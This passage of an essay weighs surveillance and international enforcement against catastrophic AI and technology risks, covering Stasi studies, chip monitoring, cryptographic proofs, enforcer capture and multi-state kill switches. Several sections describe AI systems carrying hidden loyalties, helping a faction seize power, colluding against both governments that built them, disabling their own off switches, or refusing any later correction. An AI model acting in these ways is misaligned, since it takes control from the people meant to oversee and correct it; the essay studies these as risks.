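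*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the lasting effects of Stasi spying by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government set most policies for the whole country, but each district's Stasi office decided how intensively to spy, so these counties could have similar policies but different numbers of informers. To separate the effects of spying from those of everything else the regime did, the study uses only the differences in spying that came from the districts' strategies.

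After reunification, people in the more heavily monitored counties trusted strangers less, took less interest in politics and were less likely to work for themselves. The economists estimate that raising the density of informers by one standard deviation, a little over a third of the average, lowered income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. They also estimate that it reduced trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and lower educational attainment explains much of the effect on income. The later journal version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), also reports lasting damage to trust, income and employment.

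A loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times the $140 that the freedom tag is supposed to cost. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Stasi served a dictatorship and turned people's friends into spies, which a freedom tag would not require. The tag might make strangers trust one another more, as Bostrom hopes, because anyone who attacked or cheated someone would be caught. The study gives more reason to worry about trust in the authorities, which also fell where the Stasi had more informers.

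### Surveillance with AI

The Stasi could only follow as many people as its staff and informers had time for. AI removes much of that limit. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes a Chinese system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that reportedly links identity cards to people's physical features and continuously looks for behaviour that might indicate unrest. The authorities sometimes act on its uncertain predictions, so the false-alarm problem is already real.

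General-purpose AI can also help people build such systems. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool and write advertising for it. The advertising described how reports could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

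Democracies use similar technology. The Human Rights Foundation reports that Indian police brought vans with 360-degree cameras to mass youth protests about leaked exam papers. The vans scanned the crowds and compared faces with police databases, and activists are challenging this in court. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, a police officer in a helicopter told demonstrators, "I have all of you on camera. I'm going to come to your house." Biometric Update's *Police, federal video surveillance of anti-ICE protests in Los Angeles raise alarms* notes that the city's police have long had access to facial recognition, so people had reason to take the remark seriously.

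These cases show what governments can do, but not how many people stayed home as a result. Tech Policy Press concedes that there may not yet be much evidence of how such tools affect protesters.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, expects AI to enforce almost any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, but with instant fines. His prediction points to a harm that false-alarm rates don't measure, because people often find out that a law is bad when others break it. In many countries, gay people helped change public opinion by forming relationships and building communities while the law still forbade it, and a detector that made no mistakes would have caught all of them.

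### Lost research and delayed benefits

Enforcement would require more than monitoring people. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks a government that wanted to suppress the secret would have to close every university physics department without being able to say why. Students and professors would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out.

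Governments already restrict some research. American defence agencies can order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret. Information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies also tried and failed to stop researchers from publishing strong encryption methods. Those methods now protect bank accounts and private messages, so the restriction would have held back a defensive technology.

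Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether a restriction is justified. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that letting a few experts put subjects off limits protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. Even considering voluntary silence can draw extra attention to the results in question, as happened when scientists debated whether to publish some research on bird flu.

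MIRI's draft AI treaty would ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's notes, but an algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper or in someone's head. Enforcing the ban strictly would mean monitoring what researchers write and say to each other.

If some researchers ignored the ban, the draft's limit on unmonitored chips would have to keep falling until it covered home computers. Owning a powerful computer would then require a licence, or software that reported what the owner did with it.

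Delay also does harm. Bostrom discusses the possibility of a "bleeding world", which loses a great deal while it waits, for example because people die of ageing or suffer in ways that better technology could prevent. About 60 million people die each year. If the AI that a treaty held back would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

If we count only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth those deaths as long as it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 6 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.08 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to lower it by about 2.3 points. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a halt would remove most of that risk, should therefore accept the halt, but someone who puts the risk at 1% should not, unless they also count future generations.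 Counting years of life instead of deaths would favour delay, because most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill children too.

### Whether open societies are safer

Some critics think that this much control would make catastrophe more likely, even if nobody misused it. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that most dangerous technologies have an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, and that a free society will find it sooner. Suppose the defence against a weapon arrives 20 years after the weapon does, and the weapon has a 2% chance of destroying civilisation in each of those years. The chance of surviving until the defence arrives is about 67%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 10 years and the chance of survival rises to about 82%.

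Tabarrok also doubts that governments can identify dangerous research. His example is laser enrichment, a potentially cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Companies that wanted to generate electricity would obey a ban, but a government that wanted a bomb might ignore it. When many people choose for themselves what to work on, one person's mistake does less damage, because others may be working on the remedy. Ćirković's argument that oppression creates extremists also supports openness.

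The weak point in the argument about speed is that defences take time to install. Suppose researchers will invent a defence in year 20 and the weapon in year 30, and installing the defence everywhere takes ten years. The defence is in place just as the weapon arrives. If research goes twice as fast but installation doesn't, the defence is invented in year 10 and the weapon in year 15, but installation isn't finished until year 20. Faster research has left the world exposed for five years. Some weapons may also have no defence.

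Independent decisions also have a downside, known as the unilateralist's curse. The more laboratories choose for themselves, the more likely one is to misjudge a dangerous experiment. An open society also may not stay open after an attack. Bostrom imagines that if nuclear bombs were easy to make, governments would end up raiding homes and executing people on the spot for having the wrong materials.

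Tabarrok's argument is strongest against monitoring everyone and restricting science in general, since nobody knows which discoveries will turn out to be protective. It is much weaker against controls on something rare that has few peaceful uses, such as plutonium, because guarding it has not done much to slow protective work like vaccine research.

### Watching chips instead of people

The simplest way to protect privacy is to monitor fewer things. Suppose the coalition checks 10,000 large data centres, ten of which are doing something forbidden, with a detector as accurate as the one used on 8 billion people. It will flag all ten and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of its alarms will be correct. Inspectors could visit all of these roughly 20 sites in a week without arresting anyone.

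Inspections of data centres can reveal commercial and military secrets and, depending on what the inspectors look at, people's private lives. Many of the chips in a data centre are used to answer people's questions, including questions about their health or their marriages. An inspector who read those conversations to check that they were harmless would be carrying out mass surveillance. Limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate avoids this, because nobody has to read the conversations.

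This approach works only while dangerous projects need many chips. It does nothing about a pathogen made in a kitchen, and little about an AI small enough to train on a few home computers. For those dangers, Bostrom mentions requiring the tag only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern." That would spare most people, but it would miss anyone who had never attracted attention. If the list included 90% of the 8,000 dangerous people, 800 would go unwatched.

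In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) would rather use the law to keep such systems from spreading. They suggest bans on facial recognition, limits on how long organisations can keep data, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. A coalition could adopt all of these and still count chips, but it could not build the Panopticon.

### Structured transparency and cryptographic proofs

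Even a system that collects a lot of information can limit who sees it. Bostrom calls this "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system before it could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the facts needed for their decision. An officer investigating a possible pathogen might learn that someone had bought three particular ingredients, but not what else they bought or whom they met.

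Requiring several bodies to approve a request makes abuse harder, but it also blocks some proper requests. If five bodies must all agree and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request, one improper request in 100,000 gets through. If each body approves 95% of proper requests, about 23% of proper requests are blocked. Both figures assume that the bodies decide independently, which they may not do in a crisis.

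A system that never releases a name can still identify someone if officials can keep asking it questions. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of people who fit, so 33 answers are enough to single out one person among 8 billion. The system would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

Cryptography can go further and prove a single fact without revealing the information behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is which. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that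 the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

In principle, an AI company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a training run had stayed below a legal limit without revealing its code or data. A company that makes DNA could similarly check an order against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences without learning what was on the list or revealing the order to the list's keeper.

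The proof still reveals its conclusion. If the DNA company refuses an order, the customer learns that something in it is probably on the list, and could work out more of the list by placing many slightly different orders. A proof about an AI company's records also can't show that the records are complete, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared chips. Proving something about a very large calculation can take far more computing power than the calculation itself, so this is currently impractical for the biggest training runs.

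### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether surveillance could protect freedom as well as restrict it. His idea, "provably beneficial surveillance", is a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including privacy and the freedom to pursue most science. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, backed by mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

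He sees some reasons for encouragement. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, but he thinks large technology companies and the NSA have done surprisingly little harm to individuals given how much they know, and he wants to understand why. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely split the work among organisations with different motives, and have faced no real competition, so designers have barely tried some obvious improvements. He cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what can happen when the people in charge put users first.

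The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple can't imprison anyone and its customers can buy another phone. A system that had to stop every attempt at mass murder would need police to enforce it and couldn't let anyone opt out. Penney's results also suggest that the NSA did some harm that is easy to overlook, because readers who avoid an article don't file a complaint.

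Nielsen leaves open how to build such a system and what "beneficial" should mean. He is extremely hesitant to accept anything like the Panopticon, and suspects there are alternatives. However well designed, the system would have to take in a great deal of information about innocent people to recognise the few who were dangerous. The guarantees could only control what happened to that information afterwards.

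People would also have to believe the guarantees, or they would censor themselves anyway. Before the whole world depended on the system, a government could introduce it in a few regions and tell everyone there how it worked. Researchers could then check whether people stopped reading about dirty bombs.

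## Who restrains the enforcers

A promise that a monitoring system will leave innocent people alone is only as reliable as the people who run it. Suppose an enforcer is strong enough to stop any reckless actor on Earth. If nobody can stop the enforcer, it is free to act recklessly itself. If a stronger body can stop it, that body poses the same problem.

This regress can end in two ways. Several actors might be able to stop the enforcer together, even though none could alone. Or the enforcer's power might be narrow. An agency that can switch off chips can stop a training run, but without an army it can't put down a revolt. It could still demand concessions in exchange for leaving everyone's computers on.

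The philosopher Michael Huemer is an anarchist, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he admits that he can't answer one argument for an intrusive state. Like Bostrom, he worries about technology that would let individuals cause a global catastrophe. He doubts that defences or controls on particular technologies will be enough, and the remaining option is to monitor everyone, government officials above all. He asks his readers for a better idea. One reader replies that the state has been the best tool a small group ever had for ruining whole peoples. Huemer agrees, but points out that this doesn't tell us how to stop the individuals.

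### Capture, mandate creep and permanence

A faction can capture an enforcer and use it for its own ends. The faction might be a political party, a group of generals or the companies the enforcer is supposed to police. Fortune (2026) describes a long-standing worry about "industrial capture", in which a handful of AI companies work closely with governments and everyone's safety depends on the incentives and rivalries of the people in charge. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders now want outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Those institutions would probably have to hire their experts from the same companies.

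Mandate creep happens when an enforcer gains power by counting more and more behaviour as reckless, rather than by seizing it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect this to happen with AI. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions. It might start by restricting chip exports, then license each new model, ban developers from publishing model weights, and limit where researchers can travel. The next powerful technology would prompt similar demands, and the emergency measures would become a permanent expansion of state power.

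The history that Kapoor and Narayanan recount is more mixed than this prediction, because creep can be reversed where courts and legislatures can still overrule the enforcer. Terrorism with dynamite helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers, which lasted. But American restrictions on encryption software ended after court rulings and a change of government policy, and a 1995 bill to criminalize putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet was much narrower by the time it passed.

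Either of these failures would be as serious as a catastrophe if it became permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan studied this danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones didn't last. Hitler's regime fell after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarianism's short duration was inherent or just luck.

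Caplan answers that such regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in them. Future leaders who can see freer and richer countries may lose faith, but a regime that shuts out foreign influence falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers any movement towards world government the main political danger. He considers anything that solves the succession problem the main technological danger. According to Assadi, drugs that stopped ageing would let a leader stay in office indefinitely. AI officials wouldn't age at all, and someone could restore them from an earlier copy if their goals drifted.

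One of Caplan's readers objects that a world government would have no foreign enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. This is less reassuring when the government's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, since it can always justify those powers by claiming that another catastrophe is coming.

### Why AI makes capture easier

Tyrants have always needed soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to pass on the orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

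They describe several ways a coup could happen. A head of state or the head of a company could openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty, which it might then pass on to systems it helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan the coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

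An enforcement body would be unusually well placed to attempt a coup, because it would have advanced AI, legal authority to use force, and a respectable reason for keeping secrets. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

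A reader of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust AI to seize power for them with few people available to control it. If the AI was misaligned, it could keep the power, so an enforcer built to prevent an AI takeover could end up causing one.

Narayanan makes a broader objection in slides for a World Bank conference. He thinks many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power and leave society less resilient. If safety depends on one chokepoint, a single discovery that makes powerful models cheap to train can suddenly remove the protection. He proposes spreading defences through society instead. This is a strong argument for the kind of defensive technology Buterin wants, but it is less convincing for dangers that have no defence.

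### Why the absence of an enforcer may not keep power divided

The best reply to these worries is that a race without an enforcer could also end in a monopoly. The blog Planned Obsolescence considers what would happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The leading companies are now only months apart. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI might then be so far ahead that only the same company's AI could defend against it. Police and armies would depend on an unelected company, which might have trained its systems to obey its chief executive.

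Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent this, but the closer the race, the less time each has for safety. Planned Obsolescence prefers commitments that a third party can verify, which means some kind of enforcement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) has the same difficulty. It praises competition for helping to prevent concentrated power, but also calls for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that respected such a limit would lose to one that didn't, unless someone enforced it on both.

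Competition could also weaken democracy even if nobody wins. Governments have had to treat citizens reasonably well partly because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. Some oil states already depend much less on their people, and are less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, every government would depend less on its people, and those that kept people involved in decisions might fall behind those that didn't.

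Defenders of enforcement can also say that an agency with a narrow mandate is not a world government. An agency that inspects data centres has no say over taxes, schools or newspapers. Even Bostrom's singleton could be an alliance or a shared moral code. The inspectors of the Chemical Weapons Convention have worked since 1997 without turning into a government, but they had no power to stop Syria from using sarin after it joined. An agency able to stop Syria by force would have needed the kind of power people fear.

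### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose the world has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Enforcement cuts this to 0.2%, but adds a yearly chance t of irreversible tyranny. Let b be how bad tyranny is compared with catastrophe, so that b = 1 means they are equally bad. Over a single year, enforcement is the better choice if

0.2% + b × t < 1%,

which means that t has to be below 0.8% divided by b.

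Over a longer period, assume that whichever disaster comes first is final. If we count a catastrophe as a loss of 1, the expected loss over N years without enforcement is 1 − 0.99^N. With enforcement it is

(0.002 + b × t) / (0.002 + t) × (1 − (0.998 − t)^N).

The fraction is how bad a failure is on average, and the rest is the chance that one has happened by year N. The table shows how high t can be before enforcement does more harm than good.

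| Period | Tyranny half as bad as catastrophe | Equally bad | Twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.39% |
| 100 years | No limit | 0.8% | 0.30% |
| 1,000 years | No limit | 0.8% | 0.03% |

If the two disasters are equally bad, the length of the period doesn't affect the case for enforcement. If tyranny is worse, a long period counts against enforcement, because some disaster becomes very likely with or without it, and enforcement makes that disaster more likely to be tyranny.

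In the left-hand column, enforcement is the better choice over a century even if tyranny is certain to follow at once, which seems absurd. This happens because catastrophe is 63% likely without enforcement, while certain tyranny counts as a loss of only 50%. The comparison leaves out the years of freedom before the catastrophe. A free world lasts 100 years on average without enforcement and 1/(0.002 + t) years with it, so someone who cares only about how long freedom lasts should reject enforcement whenever t is above 0.8%.

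Nobody knows t, but an estimate by Caplan gives a starting point. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.005% a year, which is below every limit in the table.

Caplan doesn't draw that conclusion. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against a threat may be more dangerous than the threat. His 5% also covers futures in which nobody builds an enforcer, and he chose it before modern AI existed. If an enforcer made lasting tyranny ten times as likely, its annual chance t would be about 0.05%, and the chance of it arising within a thousand years about 40%. Enforcement would still be worthwhile over a century in all three columns, but not over a thousand years if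 tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe.

The assumed risk of catastrophe matters just as much. If Caplan is right that people exaggerate it, and enforcement only cuts it from 0.1% a year to 0.02%, the limit in the middle column falls from 0.8% to 0.08%. But if the race without an enforcer also carries a 0.3% yearly risk of permanent tyranny that enforcement removes, the limit rises from 0.8% to 1.1%.

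People will disagree about b, which depends on who the tyrants are. According to the abstract of *The totalitarian threat*, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to try to change human nature. A faction that only wanted to stay in charge might therefore be much less cruel than one with an ideology, although it could still keep humanity from ever choosing anything better.

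### Narrow mandates and expiry dates

The simplest way to limit an enforcer is to write down what it may do. James Madison, a main drafter of the American constitution, doubted that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", could stop people hungry for power. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, quotes him in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). A written mandate needs a court that can overrule the enforcer and somebody who will obey the court.

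An enforcer is also easier to restrain if it lacks the equipment to exceed its mandate. Inspectors who can only measure how fast chips exchange data can't read anyone's messages, even if a new director wants them to. Members could decide in advance which measures they would never accept, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to do.

But a narrow mandate may stop working. As algorithms improve, a rule about large data centres has to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, so the enforcer will have good reasons to ask for wider powers. The members could stop the mandate from growing without their consent by requiring a new treaty each time the threshold fell, but they would have to accept that the rule would gradually become useless if they refused.

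With an expiry date, enforcement ends unless the enforcer wins a vote to continue it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to stop it. This is especially useful if the coalition only needs enforcement until defences are ready. If the chance of tyranny is 0.3% per year, the total chance is about 6% over 20 years and 26% over a century.

Legislators often renew temporary powers. The Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. An expiry date also doesn't protect against an enforcer that controls the vote to renew its powers. Building the expiry into the hardware would help, as in Buterin's plan for chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week. A faction would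 then have to take control of all three bodies or redesign the chips.

### Several hands on the switch

Another approach gives many states the means to stop the enforcer. A multi-sovereign scheme from 2026, which builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, would have an international body gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites and develop AI there for its members. The body could punish a state by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general.

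The members would have their own off switches for the chips, including those the body used. Roughly 30% of the members would have to act together to shut the chips off, though the scheme allows a higher threshold. As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities to limit deaths.

The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose ten members decide independently. Each has a 60% chance of acting if the body is abusing its power, and a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it is. The results are as follows.

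| Members needed | Chance of halting an abusive body | Chance of halting an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 99% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 63% | 0.01% |
| All 10 | 0.6% | Almost zero |

A low threshold for using the switch is easier to defend than a low threshold for restraining a police force, because the switch turns off the dangerous machines along with the enforcer's. If it is used by mistake, everyone loses some computing time, but a reckless project can't carry on using the same chips. A project with smuggled chips would benefit, though.

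The low threshold also lets any three members threaten to shut down the world's computers unless they get concessions. The coalition could discourage this by requiring them to switch off their own chips first. Guaranteeing that the switches worked would be harder. The body would have the best AI in the world, and might use it to disable the switches or defend the sites against missiles. The scheme forbids it to use advanced AI for anything except a few purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences, but that rule too exists only on paper. The members would need to test the switches regularly, and to keep enough computing power outside the body's control to notice if it was cheating. Firing missiles at a site could also start a war between the states that share it.

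### Leaving enforcement to AI

People can be bribed, frightened or replaced, so some proposals give part of the job to AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, American and Chinese AIs design a new one, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two sides. Neither later orders nor retraining can change that purpose.

Such a system would be hard for either side to capture, provided each could check that the other hadn't hidden a loyalty in it. Those checks would probably rely on AI too. Planned Obsolescence points out that if both countries' systems were misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*. People would need ways to examine the new system without relying on the systems that designed it.

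A system that ignores all later orders would also make any mistake in the treaty permanent. It would be safer to let the two governments amend the system or shut it down if they both agreed. A faction would then have to capture both governments to misuse it. If each government independently had a 10% chance of being captured, the chance of both being captured would be 1%.

A more modest idea is to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. This could restore the check that the troops in Moscow provided. But thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, whereas soldiers make up their own minds. If someone has given that model a hidden loyalty, every copy might obey an unlawful order. An enforcer could reduce this danger by using models from several developers and letting outside auditors inspect how each was trained. But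 even a perfectly law-abiding AI would obey a faction that had taken over the legislature and rewritten the law.

The AI should also do no more than refuse. If it arrested officials it judged to be breaking the law, it would become the enforcer, and people would need a way to restrain it.

This question was behind a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken against giving up human control. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting to surrender it. Amodei wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy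 or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task.

Enforcement makes it hard to separate AIs that do tasks from AIs that govern. Comparing chip records with sales figures is a task, while deciding which country to punish is governing. But if an escaped system could do irreparable damage within hours, people might have no time to decide anything after the alarm. They would have to choose the response beforehand, and the AI would decide whether the conditions for carrying it out had been met. The coalition could at least limit automatic responses to ones it could undo, such as cutting off a data centre's power, and leave decisions about missile strikes and arrests to people.

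Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks none of the AI companies has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build it. A ban would also need an enforcer, but people could enforce it with weaker AI, and those people would eventually have to hand over power to successors who might not share their views.
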